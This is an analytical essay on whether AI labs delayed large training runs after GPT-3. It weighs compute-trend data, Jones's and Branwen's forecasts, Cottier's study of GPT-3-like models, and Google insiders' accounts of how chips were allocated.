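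Epoch AI's *Large-scale AI models* labels the Gemini Ultra entry "speculative", which means the estimate could be up to 30 times too high or too low. When Epoch AI used test scores alone to estimate the compute of models whose compute was already known, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the Gemini Ultra estimate were too high by that factor, the model would have used 72 times as much compute as GPT-3, about the same as GPT-4. However, all three published estimates are well above the line, so Gemini Ultra is the model most likely to have crossed it first.

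Meta published the figures needed to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 121 times GPT-3. Meta released the model on 23 July 2024, four days short of four years after Jones's post. The first 100-fold model therefore came out 32 months after the forecast at the earliest, probably at 40 months, and certainly within 48. Even the earliest of these dates makes "timelines measured in months" wrong for a 100-fold run.

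### Slowdown or return to trend?

Being wrong about a 100-fold jump is compatible with steady growth, and the same models can show how steady it was. If compute rises from C1 to C2 over t years, the yearly growth factor is

g = (C2 / C1)^(1/t)

Training compute grew 8-fold from GPT-3 to PaLM in a little over 22 months, or 3.1 times a year. It grew about 8-fold again from PaLM to GPT-4 in only 11 months, or more than 9 times a year. The total growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 67-fold in just under 34 months, or 4.5 times a year, with a range of 3.2 to 5.9 because GPT-4's compute is uncertain. If GPT-4's compute was at the low end of its estimated range, growth after PaLM was 3.5 times a year, hardly faster than before, so the late acceleration is likely but not certain.

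Epoch AI has published two long-run growth rates to compare this with. *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the compute of notable models grew 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated dashboard, gives 5 times a year for the largest language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for that rate. The next table starts from GPT-3 and compares each later model with the size that steady growth would have produced by its publication date.

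| Published | Model | Actual multiple of GPT-3 | At 4.1 times a year | At 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 2.7 | 7 | 9 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 8.0 | 14 | 20 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 67 (estimate) | 52 | 90 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 159 (estimate) | 144 | 290 |

Measured this way, training runs fell behind the trend and then caught up. Megatron-Turing NLG came eight or nine months later than the trend predicted for a model of its size, and PaLM came five to seven months later. GPT-4 closed most or all of the gap. These delays were modest, though, and growth at these rates would not have produced a 100-fold run until between April and September 2023. Jones had forecast a jump of about three years' growth in a few months, rather than a continuation of the trend.

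Even the modest slowdown depends on starting from GPT-3, which may have been ahead of its time. GPT-3 used about 165 times the compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published 15 months earlier. In a 2021 online discussion, one participant plotted how accurately language models predicted a standard set of newspaper text and judged GPT-3 to be one or two years early. Branwen replied that such scores were nearly meaningless, because nobody could say in advance which abilities would appear at which score. That is a good objection to using the chart to dismiss GPT-3's importance, but a weaker one to using it to judge whether GPT-3's prediction accuracy came early.

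The departures from trend are less dramatic when measured by training compute. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Google Brain published Meena, a chatbot that Epoch estimates took 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That was about a third of GPT-3's compute, though Meena was a far smaller model. At the long-run growth rates of 4.1 and 5 times a year, going from Meena's compute to GPT-3's would have taken eight or nine months, so GPT-3 was four or five months early. Projecting from Meena, PaLM arrived almost exactly on time at the lower rate and about three months late at the higher one, while GPT-4 was between two and seven months early.

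"Return to trend" is therefore the better description of 2020 to 2023, although 2021 was a sparse year. The evidence for it isn't fully independent, since Epoch fitted both trends partly to these same models. It is also weak evidence about whether institutions held back, because the trend in training compute depends partly on what companies chose to spend. If executives had approved smaller runs than they could afford every year, the trend would still be smooth, and the models on it would still reflect their caution.

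### The older trend that would have produced the jump

Another trend did point to a run of the size Jones described. In 2018 OpenAI had reported that the compute of the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or more than 11-fold growth a year. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) extended OpenAI's chart to early 2021 and found that the compute of the largest run had doubled less than once in three years, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. Keeping to the trend would have taken a run with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which he estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

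Lyzhov dates the start of the slowdown to around 2018, two years before GPT-3 was released, so it is hard to attribute the delay to disbelief in language models alone. He estimates that GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much training compute as any earlier AI system.

But OpenAI's trend ended with two outliers. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* reports that the first two models above 10^23 FLOP were DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, and that they used over ten times more compute than any earlier model. The next model on that scale was Meena, more than two years later. Ending the trend line on these outliers makes it too steep, and makes whatever follows look like stagnation. A commenter who examined Epoch's data made the same point about the apparent slowdown after 2018. The Go programs do show that a rich company could far exceed the trend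 when it wanted to, though no company did so for language in 2021.

### How training dates change the picture

The date an organisation finished training a model is more useful for judging whether the organisation was slow to act than the publication date, which is when outsiders found out. For two of these models, the dates are far apart.

DeepMind had trained Gopher by December 2020, within about seven months of GPT-3's publication, but did not publish it until December 2021. Gopher used twice GPT-3's compute. Steady growth from GPT-3 would have produced a run 2.3 to 2.6 times as large as GPT-3's by the end of 2020, so the largest run was only slightly behind trend. For more than a year, it appeared to outsiders that no large Western laboratory had matched GPT-3, although DeepMind already had.

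The period of slow growth is then 2021. The largest known run used 2 times GPT-3's training compute in December 2020 and about 3 times at the end of 2021, an increase of only 1.6 times in a year. This may understate progress in 2021. PaLM was published in early April 2022, and a run of that size takes months to prepare, carry out and evaluate, so some of the work behind it was done in 2021.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent months testing and adjusting it before release. If GPT-3 had finished training on the day OpenAI published it, training compute would have grown by a factor of 6.4 a year between the two models. But GPT-3 must also have finished training some time before publication. If that was six months, the growth rate falls to 4.6 times a year, almost the same as the figure from publication dates. Using training dates therefore leaves the long-run rate about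 the same, but it narrows the slow period to roughly 2021 and places the recovery in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out that November.

### Jones's and Branwen's verdicts

In April 2021, nine months after Jones's post, a reader asked him whether he had changed his mind. The reader noted that Google had published a model with many times GPT-3's parameters, but that no known project came close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones replied that his post now seemed "shrill" and that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He regretted not making more concrete predictions.

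He thought he had been wrong to assume that his reaction to GPT-3 was close to typical. GPT-3 had changed his views enormously, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything afterwards to work on AI safety, even in circles where he would have expected it. He still believed in an overhang of several orders of magnitude, because he thought companies could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets. But convincing the people who held those budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought".

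Jones also replaced his forecast with a smaller one: a substantial chance that somebody would reveal a run ten times the size of GPT-3's within 18 months, which he considered the longest period that "measured in months" could cover. The forecast clearly failed if the 18 months are counted from his original post, because the largest published run in January 2022 was about three times the size of GPT-3's. It narrowly failed if they are counted from his reply, which moves the deadline to October 2022. By then Google had published PaLM, at 8 times the size, and Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematics, at 8.6 times.

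The word "reveal" matters because OpenAI had finished GPT-4 by October 2022 but had not made it public. GPT-4 used at least 26 times GPT-3's compute, taking the low end of Epoch's interval. A run of the size Jones expected therefore existed before the later deadline, but he could not have known.

Asked later in 2021 whether GPT-3 had used up the available overhang, Branwen said it had used up one kind, the "small-scale industrial CS R&D budget hardware overhang". He meant the computing that a company's research department can buy out of ordinary funds. Much larger models were possible, but they would need far larger budgets. He added that these budgets would still be small by the standards of other industries, about a tenth of what a drug company spends on a single failed drug candidate.

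He argued that events had supported his essay from the year before. Other laboratories had imitated GPT-3 and caught up with it, but nobody had built a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-3, as OpenAI had done in going from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He blamed corporate decision-makers who did not truly believe in scaling and saw no competition close enough to make them act. He also criticized OpenAI, which he thought had grown complacent while it turned into a software business. Even the former OpenAI staff who had founded Anthropic with $124 million seemed to him to be starting without urgency.

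Branwen's idea of a budget threshold is more useful than his account of what executives believed, because it suggests a specific obstacle. A research director may be able to approve a $5 million run alone, but a $500 million run has to go to people who compare it with data centres and acquisitions. A company could stall at that threshold even if its researchers were convinced. That would also be institutional friction, but caused by approval rules rather than disbelief. Branwen offered no evidence about how any company made such decisions.

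DeepMind had already paid for Gopher's training run, which was twice the size of GPT-3's, when Jones wrote that funders were hard to convince and Branwen wrote that nobody at the relevant companies believed in scaling. Neither man could have known about it. The run weakens Branwen's claim about belief at DeepMind, which he had described as committed to a different route. It weakens his claim about budgets less, since ordinary research funds could still cover a run of that size.

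A deeper problem with their shared inference is that the dates of training runs don't show why a delay happened. A company that was still debugging its training software would have left the same gap in 2021 as one that lacked the conviction to train a larger model.

In a later reply under Jones's post, a commenter reported that the engineers he knew who trained large models were very confident of seeing models with 100 trillion parameters before the end of the decade, but not within the next two years. This is secondhand testimony from a few people, but it suggests that someone could believe in scaling and still expect slower progress than Jones did.

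In his 2022 essay, Branwen wrote that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, Meta was releasing one publicly, and DeepMind and Google Brain were making scale a priority. He still called scaling a minority view among researchers, and warned that the wrong person in the wrong job could stop the next large project. But he now also mentioned causes outside the laboratories. The pandemic had distracted everyone, and a chip shortage was dragging on. Many researchers had never obtained an A100, the successor to the V100, and still relied on five-year-old V100s. He offered these mainly as reasons for the gap between the best AI systems and ordinary ones, so he was not retracting his 2021 comment, but they do make belief about scaling a less complete explanation than it had been there.

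Over the next two years, he expected large investments in chips by Google, Facebook and others to come into use, and $10 million training runs to become an ordinary operating expense. He also predicted that PaLM would remain the largest dense model by parameter count, because new research showed that developers had been training on too little text. Llama 3.1 fits that prediction, with 15 times PaLM's compute but only three-quarters of its parameters. He wrongly expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and in a later note he called this his most important mistake.

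Branwen worried less about delays caused by sceptical individuals or a weak economy than about a war over Taiwan, which could destroy the chip factories. He argued that companies could make up for lost time later as long as hardware kept improving, because the delay would build up an overhang. OpenAI was within months of finishing GPT-4 when he wrote this.

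## Case studies of the groups that built models like GPT-3

Jones and Branwen inferred what companies believed from the models those companies had not published, whereas Ben Cottier, then a research fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked some of the people involved. His findings, summarised in the think tank's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, are the most systematic evidence on what slowed other developers after GPT-3. By "diffusion" he means the spread of models, code, data and ideas between developers.

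Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research, mostly between April and August 2022. He studied nine models in detail and interviewed or corresponded with about 30 people, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense text-predicting model trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. Seven of the nine models met this definition, including GPT-3. The other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, were attempts that did not meet it.

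Cottier gives 90% confidence intervals for most of his estimates, but many of these express his own confidence and aren't statistical results. He acknowledges that many of his conclusions depend on argument and intuition, and that his estimates often span a factor of ten. In the study's accompanying database, he warns that the data are incomplete and the sources not always the most reliable.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem for the overhang question, because all nine models came from developers that had decided to attempt a large training run. A company that considered a large run and turned it down produced no model to study, and Cottier notes that outsiders don't see all the decisions not to pay for one.

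### The first better model and the first replication

DeepMind finished Gopher, which Cottier considers the first model better than GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The first explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 that he judged successful was OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication.

The 23-month gap overstates how hard replication was. Most developers had little reason to copy GPT-3 exactly, because a larger model or one in another language was more impressive. Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models released before OPT-175B, and none was an explicit copy. He estimates that Meta took 78 days to produce OPT-175B once it started, including 33 days of training. Most of the 23 months had therefore passed before the project began, though by then Meta had better chips and published methods to work with.

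It is also doubtful whether OPT-175B matched GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues (2022), the Meta researchers who built it, call the two models comparable. Cottier accepted this because OPT-175B's accuracy was about 2% lower on average across 14 tests, which only just met his threshold. Readers then told him that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse. Cottier replied that if he were starting again, he probably wouldn't count it as a successful replication.

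### What GPT-3 cost, and what it cost to repeat

Cottier separated the cost of the final training run from the cost of all the compute a project used, including experiments and failed attempts.

| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final-run cost | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| Total compute cost | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
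| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The totals partly answer a commenter's objection in 2020 that Jones had estimated the cost of only one training run. Cottier assumed that a whole project uses about three times the compute of its final run, with a range of two to five. A researcher at an industry laboratory had told him that preliminary work almost certainly takes at least half of a project's compute, and that a team learning from scratch might use ten times as much compute on preliminary work as on the final run.

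Multiplying GPT-3's final-run cost by 100 gives $1.2 billion, close to the sum Jones thought one company might spend. If spending on experiments grew in proportion, the total would be $4.9 billion, or about a quarter of the annual research budget of Google, Amazon or Microsoft. A company would find that much harder to approve than Jones's figure, though spending on small-model experiments might not grow that much. At OPT-175B's costs, the same project would cost $170 million for the final run and $600 million in total. A company that waited two years could have saved most of the money, so waiting could have made sense even if it believed in scaling.

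The $12 million estimate may be too high, however. GPT-3 took 405 V100-years to train, or about 3.5 million chip-hours, so $12 million implies a price of about $3.40 an hour. In 2022, Google Cloud charged $2.93 an hour for the newer A100 and a similar price for the V100. Cottier assumes that an organisation with its own chips pays 30% of the rental price. At 30% of $2.93, the run would have cost about $3.1 million, which is below the bottom of his interval. Chip time may have cost more when OpenAI trained GPT-3, but OpenAI used a cluster Microsoft had provided and may have paid much less than the public price. Jones's $5 million is at the bottom of Cottier's interval and is at least as plausible as the central estimate.

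The fall in cost is more plausible than the starting figure. The A100 has 2.5 times the V100's peak speed and, in its larger version, 2.5 times the memory, so fewer chips can hold the same model. Cottier estimates that the A100 can be up to six times more efficient overall. Zhang and colleagues report that developing OPT-175B had one-seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint. This is a similar reduction, although a carbon footprint also depends on the source of the electricity.

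### Compute first, expertise second

Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle across all developers, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. Successful groups needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for compute. He estimated that an average project's total compute cost was 16 times its salary cost, with a range of 3 to 81. He put the cost of collecting GPT-3's raw training text at only $660,000.

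The salary comparison understates how scarce expertise was, because it leaves out the difficulty of finding people who can do the work. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that universities struggled to hire engineers who could write software for training across many chips. The researcher also said that a team needs enough compute to train the model several times, since the first attempt will probably fail. Only laboratories with teams of ten or more had succeeded, with the possible exception of BLOOM, an openly available model from a large collaboration that Hugging Face started.

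Money and expertise can partly replace each other. Cottier expressed this with a formula for a project's compute budget, B:

B = K × Q × P × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and P is the rental price per operation when a chip runs at full speed. U is the fraction of that speed the team achieves, D is the fraction of the rental price the team pays, and K is the project's total compute divided by the final run's compute.

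For a model with GPT-3's compute on rented A100s in 2022, Q × P is about $820,000. An expert team might reach half the chips' full speed (U = 0.5), use as much compute on experiments as on the final run (K = 2) and own its chips (D = 0.3). It would spend about $1 million. A less experienced team might reach 30% of full speed, use five times the final run's compute in total and rent its chips at a 37% discount. It would spend about $8.6 million on the same model.

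Allowing for uncertainty, Cottier concluded that only the best three to seven laboratories could build a model like GPT-3 with $2 million. With $10 million, about four people with two years' experience between them could do it. He was 70% confident that these conclusions were roughly right.

Both sums were small for a large technology company, since $10 million is 0.05% of a $20 billion research budget. AI21 Labs, the start-up behind Jurassic-1, had reportedly raised only $34.5 million before it announced the model, and Cottier estimates that training it cost a few million dollars. The obstacle he ranks first therefore explains why universities and small companies did not build such models, but not why Google took so long.

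### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 with almost no money. It first used free time on Google's TPUs, but this was not enough for a model of that size. CoreWeave, a new cloud company, then gave it free use of Nvidia chips in return for testing the hardware and showing CoreWeave what large training runs require. In January 2022, EleutherAI finished GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model trained with about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 30% of GPT-3's compute.

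Stella Biderman, one of the team's main contributors, told Cottier that the group had already trained several models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. It took many of its training settings from the GPT-3 paper, which Cottier thinks saved about a month. The chips ran at 38% of their peak speed, a respectable rate for a project in which two people did most of the work. Biderman still thought the group had probably been a bit lucky to succeed with so little testing. Her account supports the suggestion, made by a commenter on Jones's post, that engineers learn to train very large models by training smaller ones first.

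Cottier says EleutherAI didn't reach GPT-3's size because it lacked chips, which he blames on CoreWeave's budget and the chip shortage. Sid Black, the lead contributor to EleutherAI's model, told him that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more chips. After reading Cottier's doubts about this, Black put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40% to 50%. Cottier's own confidence that the team would have succeeded by February 2022 with enough compute was 65% in one post and "more than 20%" in another, which shows that some of his probabilities are rough.

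A participant in EleutherAI replied with a different account, saying that the group could have trained a full-size model and that it didn't partly by choice. If so, the case is weaker evidence that compute was the binding constraint. It would also mean that a group founded to copy GPT-3, which presumably believed that scale mattered, could still decide that a full-size copy was not worth the effort.

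### What Google and DeepMind lacked

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they seemed to lack the insight that such models were useful and improved predictably with scale. This is the study's most direct support for the overhang hypothesis, because it identifies the organisations' limited understanding as the obstacle.

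But the finding applies to the period before GPT-3 was public. In Cottier's account, both laboratories got the missing insight from GPT-3 and then built Gopher, PaLM and Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model. Jones and Branwen needed disbelief to explain what happened after May 2020, when anyone could read the results.

Cottier estimates that Google took 18 months to train a model better than GPT-3, and he believes the main reason was that it found language-model scaling relatively uninteresting. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told him that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI, but that it was unclear to her whether such a model would have been a priority. Her statement supports the claim that Google had the resources, but it doesn't establish why Google took so long. For that, Cottier relies on much the same inference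 as Jones and Branwen, that a company with the resources that didn't build such a model must not have seen the value in it.

The 18 months also make Google look less active than it was. By September 2021, Google had trained the base model behind LaMDA with slightly more compute than GPT-3. Cottier does not count this model as catching up with GPT-3, because it probably performed worse.

Turc also said she didn't think GPT-3's size and results had surprised researchers at the forefront of the field, though she found the engineering impressive. If she was right, those researchers may have already understood the benefits of scale but lacked somebody willing to pay for it. Cottier thinks it plausible that DeepMind's researchers were about as aware of the benefits as OpenAI's, but that OpenAI was more willing to bet on scaling. Unwillingness to bet is still institutional friction, but publishing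 better evidence for scaling would not necessarily remove it.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind and last author on the Gopher paper, told Cottier that colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019. That was more than six months before GPT-3 became public. They wanted the models for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Irving also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

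Irving's account is hard to reconcile with Branwen's picture of a laboratory committed to building intelligence one module at a time, because at least one group at DeepMind was already interested in larger language models. The push suggests that the organisation had been giving that group less support than it could, but Irving did not say how much less. He also did not make clear whether the push came from private knowledge of GPT-3, the paper or the publicity that followed.

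This evidence concerns models near GPT-3's size. PaLM, the largest in the study, used eight times as much compute as GPT-3. The finding that Google and DeepMind had enough chips and engineers for such models does not establish that they could have carried out a run 100 times larger than GPT-3's.

### How early GPT-3 was

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He combined three guesses about when a model with GPT-3's compute would otherwise have appeared. If OpenAI was ahead of schedule, some of the quiet period after GPT-3 occurred because other laboratories were reaching that scale at the normal time.

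| Basis of the guess | Months after GPT-3 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trends in training compute | 25 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Models well above the average trend | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Weighted average | | | 10.9 |

The first guess is a weighted average of five trend lines, whose estimates ranged from 9 to 75 months. Cottier thought it was probably too late, because GPT-3 was a record-breaking run and an average trend predicts ordinary ones. For the second guess, he used the date when the trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, late July 2020, because models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted. The third comes from a researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who thought GPT-3 had probably led other laboratories to move to larger models about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

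The interval is narrower than the evidence justifies. Cottier gave each guess a margin of 10 months either way, which was the standard deviation of his trend-line results after he excluded the 75-month result. But a margin of one standard deviation covers only about 68% of a normal distribution, not the 90% his interval is meant to cover. He then combined the three margins as if their errors were independent, which reduced the margin to about 6 months. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the margin would stay at 10 months and the range would be 1 to 21 months. Cottier acknowledges that the first two guesses share data and that his interval should probably be wider.

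The second guess is the closest to what Cottier wanted to measure, and by that guess GPT-3 was only two months early. Projecting from Google's Meena, as in the previous section, gives four or five months. A lead of a few months is therefore easier to defend than one of nearly a year. Cottier attributes the lead to OpenAI being willing and able to pay for more compute, and he thinks willingness probably mattered more.

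He also estimates that GPT-3 sped up language-model scaling at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He based this figure on the 11 months rather than on a separate measurement, and reduced it because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising and interest in such models had been growing since 2018. He widened the range because he had "almost no knowledge" of the two companies' plans. If the estimate is roughly right, seeing a working model changed what the laboratories did, so doubts about scaling had delayed them somewhat. But the estimate does not measure how much doubt remained after GPT-3, which is needed to assess the hypothesis.

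Cottier considers publicity the most important factor that helped GPT-3-like models spread, and most of it came well after the paper. OpenAI published the paper without its usual blog post and deliberately avoided hype. Until 11 July 2020, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of the peak they reached in the week of 19 July, after people with access to the model had posted examples of it writing working code. Jones published his forecast the following week, so executives who learned about GPT-3 from the publicity had known about it for only days.

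### Finished models that stayed private

OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3 months before anyone outside could react to it. Cottier's best guess, made with low confidence, is that training ended in October 2019, seven months before publication. He allows three months for testing the model and writing the paper, so by his estimate OpenAI could have published about four months sooner. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane, "We delayed the paper", and described the delay as something the company could do about the risks of human-level AI.

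DeepMind waited longer, publishing Gopher 12 months after its training ended. Cottier estimates that nine of those months were avoidable. Irving told him that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, training data and parameters to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier suspects that DeepMind delayed publication for the same reason, but he had no direct confirmation.

DeepMind finished training Gopher about 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3, but it had the published GPT-3 results for only the last seven of those months. If other laboratories did not know that scaling worked, OpenAI's four-month delay may have held them back by up to four months. The delay in publishing Gopher kept DeepMind's lessons about training large models from other developers for most of 2021. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models significantly, though he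 did not estimate by how much.

Any study that starts from published models can also miss models that were kept secret. One reader of Cottier's work guessed that Anthropic had privately matched GPT-3 by mid-2021, but Cottier's list of GPT-3-like models has no entry for such a model.

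## Insider accounts from Google and DeepMind

Cottier inferred most of Google's intentions from the models it built, but several people who worked there have described how the company allocated its chips, which research it valued and why it kept its chatbots private. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind are the strongest test of the friction claim, because Google had plenty of money, designed its own chips and employed the inventors of the transformer.

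The accounts mix two kinds of delay. Training friction is institutional friction that delays a training run, while release friction delays public access to a model the company has already trained. Outsiders can't easily tell them apart, since in both cases they see no new model.

### The Brain credit marketplace

The most specific account of training friction comes from David Luan. He led engineering at OpenAI while it scaled up GPT-3, then spent about a year at Google, leading its work on large language models and helping run Google Brain. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 podcast interview, he recalled that at OpenAI he woke up every day afraid that Google would build a model like GPT-3 first. Google had the compute and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model.

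After he moved to Google, Luan concluded that its researchers had never been able to gather enough chips in one place. Google Brain allocated computing time through what he called the Brain credit marketplace. Each researcher had a credit to spend on chips, whose price varied with demand. To run a giant job, he said, you "had to convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work".

Others confirm that the system existed, but only Luan says that it stopped Google from building a model like GPT-3. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, two former Google researchers, described the credits and the floating price in *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. Goldie added that teams pooled their credits and used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. In February 2025, Shazeer told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jeff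 Dean & Noam Shazeer* that "basically everyone had one credit and you could pool them".

A hypothetical laboratory shows how it could have done so. Twenty researchers share 4,000 chips and hold one credit each. They receive chips in proportion to the credits they spend, so each gets 200 chips when all twenty spend their credit. Each chip averages 50 teraflop/s in training, so a petaflop/s-day takes 20 chips running for a day.

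| Size of run | One credit (200 chips) | Five credits (1,000 chips) | All 20 credits (4,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B (382 petaflop/s-days) | 38 days | 8 days | 2 days |
| GPT-3 (3,640 petaflop/s-days) | 1 year | 73 days | 18 days |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 100 years | 20 years | 5 years |

A researcher working alone can repeat T5 in five or six weeks, which is a reasonable length for a project, but would need a year to repeat GPT-3. Borrowing four teammates' credits would cut that to 73 days, which is longer than any of them would be away on holiday. Using all 20 credits would cut it to 18 days, but nobody else could train anything during that time.

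Suppose a laboratory has 20 researchers. A project of one's own is worth 10 points to a researcher's career, and one large run is worth 400 points in all. The laboratory should prefer the large run, because 20 separate projects are worth only 200. But if 300 of the points go to the person whose idea it was, the other 19 share 100, or about 5 each. Each of them does better by refusing to join, so the laboratory ends up with 20 medium runs.

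Even if each of the 19 colleagues independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, there is only a 14% chance that all of them will. The odds are better in a larger laboratory, where the organiser needs 19 volunteers out of several hundred people and can ask someone else if one refuses.

Luan thought a research leader's job was to steer people and resources towards the few ideas that were working, and he said Google lacked this habit when he worked there. He thought Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs. If it had, he said, "they would have destroyed us".

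But the marketplace didn't create the shortage of chips. A large run displaces other work however chips are allocated, and the allocation rule only determines whose consent the run needs. Dai told The Star that in 2024, after moving to central control, Google paused some research projects for about a quarter because of a large training run, and that some people abandoned theirs as a result. Luan's colleagues were protecting real research, and in 2020 nobody could be sure it was worth less than a bigger language model.

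Shazeer, whom Luan presents as the marketplace's main victim, remembers it fondly and told Patel that it worked like a universal basic income. When leaders hand out the chips, he said, hundreds of groups report that their work is going well and that they deserve more, whereas researchers with their own allocation can admit that an idea has failed and try another. He also liked the central planning behind Gemini, Google's later family of models, because it led to more collaboration and made it less likely that five groups would build the same thing. He wanted a mixture of the two. As one of Gemini's leaders at the time, he had reasons to speak well of both systems, but he had also used the marketplace himself, while Luan had mostly observed it from a senior position.

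Luan's testimony is better evidence about Google in 2021 than about Google in earlier years. He founded his own company, Adept, in January 2022, so his year at Google was roughly 2021. Training slowed that year, and he was in a position to see why. He used what he saw to explain OpenAI's earlier lead with GPT-3, which happened while he worked at OpenAI. He was also promoting Adept, and he argued that companies like it would beat OpenAI's generation for the same reason that OpenAI had beaten Google.

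A year later, in another podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *David Luan* (2025), he emphasized engineering instead. He said it had driven much of the progress in AI, and gave the example of keeping a huge cluster running when one of its machines fails. He described a modern laboratory's job as building a factory that can turn out models reliably. A company without such a factory would have struggled with a giant training run even if every researcher had given up their credits.

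The marketplace also can't fully explain how much compute Google used for its own models. T5 and two mixture-of-experts models, the Switch Transformer and GShard, fit Luan's account because they took far less compute than GPT-3. But Google Brain's chatbot Meena had already used about a third of GPT-3's compute, so someone at Google had found a way to gather many chips before OpenAI showed that it was worth doing.

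The compute used to train Google's largest language models grew about fourfold a year from Meena in January 2020 to PaLM in April 2022, close to the long-run rate for the whole field. It grew about 2.4 times a year until Google announced LaMDA, Meena's successor, in May 2021, then about 8 times a year until PaLM. The marketplace may well explain part of the slower growth, but by the end of Luan's year at Google, or soon after, the company was training PaLM on 6,144 chips at once.

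A run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would have taken PaLM's cluster about 18 months if its chips had averaged 40% of their peak speed. In the invented laboratory, too, the run takes five years even after everyone has given up all their chips. Researchers could not have arranged such a run among themselves, because somebody above them had to buy or reassign many more chips. The beliefs of Google's executives therefore matter more for a run of that size than the willingness of 19 colleagues to share.

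### What Google's leaders believed

Shazeer plainly believed in large language models, and he seems to have told Google so. *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* (International Business Times, 2024), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that he built the chatbot Meena with his colleague Daniel De Freitas and wrote a memo predicting that it could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. The *Journal* learned of this from people familiar with the memo.

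As reported, the memo was about the commercial value of a chatbot and did not request a training run 100 times larger. A reader could have agreed with all of it and still thought that Meena needed better data or fact-checking before more compute. The memo matters because its prediction of trillions in revenue would have justified almost any training budget if the executives had accepted it. Their reaction to the prediction is unknown. They may have thought it absurd, or they may have believed it and worried about losing the search business that funded the company's other work.

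In the slides for his Hot Chips keynote, Shazeer (2025) followed a section on Mesh-TensorFlow, his software for spreading one model across many processors, with the heading "I Told You So". He had been right, but people whose predictions failed seldom give keynotes. A manager at Google in 2020 heard from many confident researchers without knowing which of them would be right.

Disbelief in scale is harder to attribute to Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research from 2018 and had seen the benefits of scale long before GPT-3. He told Patel about an early project in which Google Brain used 16,000 processor cores to train a neural network on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. The network was probably 50 times larger than any before it. It learned to recognise cats without anyone labelling them and improved on the best result in a difficult image-recognition test by 60%. Dean concluded that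 Google should keep making its networks larger. In 2007 he had also worked on a much simpler kind of language model, which used counts of five-word sequences in 2 trillion words of text to help with translation.

The person in charge of AI research believed in scale, and Google's most accomplished language researcher believed in it for language, so Branwen's claim that the competitors lacked conviction cannot apply to everyone who mattered. Dean admits to a narrower misjudgment. When Patel asked why other companies had better models for a while despite Google's early ideas, Dean answered that Google had judged chatbots by the standards of a search engine, which ought to be right every time, and had not appreciated how useful they could be for tasks that nobody would take to a search engine, such as summarising a text or drafting a note to a vet.

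Shazeer made a similar concession when Patel asked whether Google regretted publishing the transformer. He said Google probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, which often showed in what other companies were doing. A company that has to see its competitors succeed before it spends heavily will be late with large training runs, even if its scientists expect the models to improve. The delay comes more from failing to foresee the commercial value of larger models than from doubting scaling laws, but both limit the budget in much the same way.

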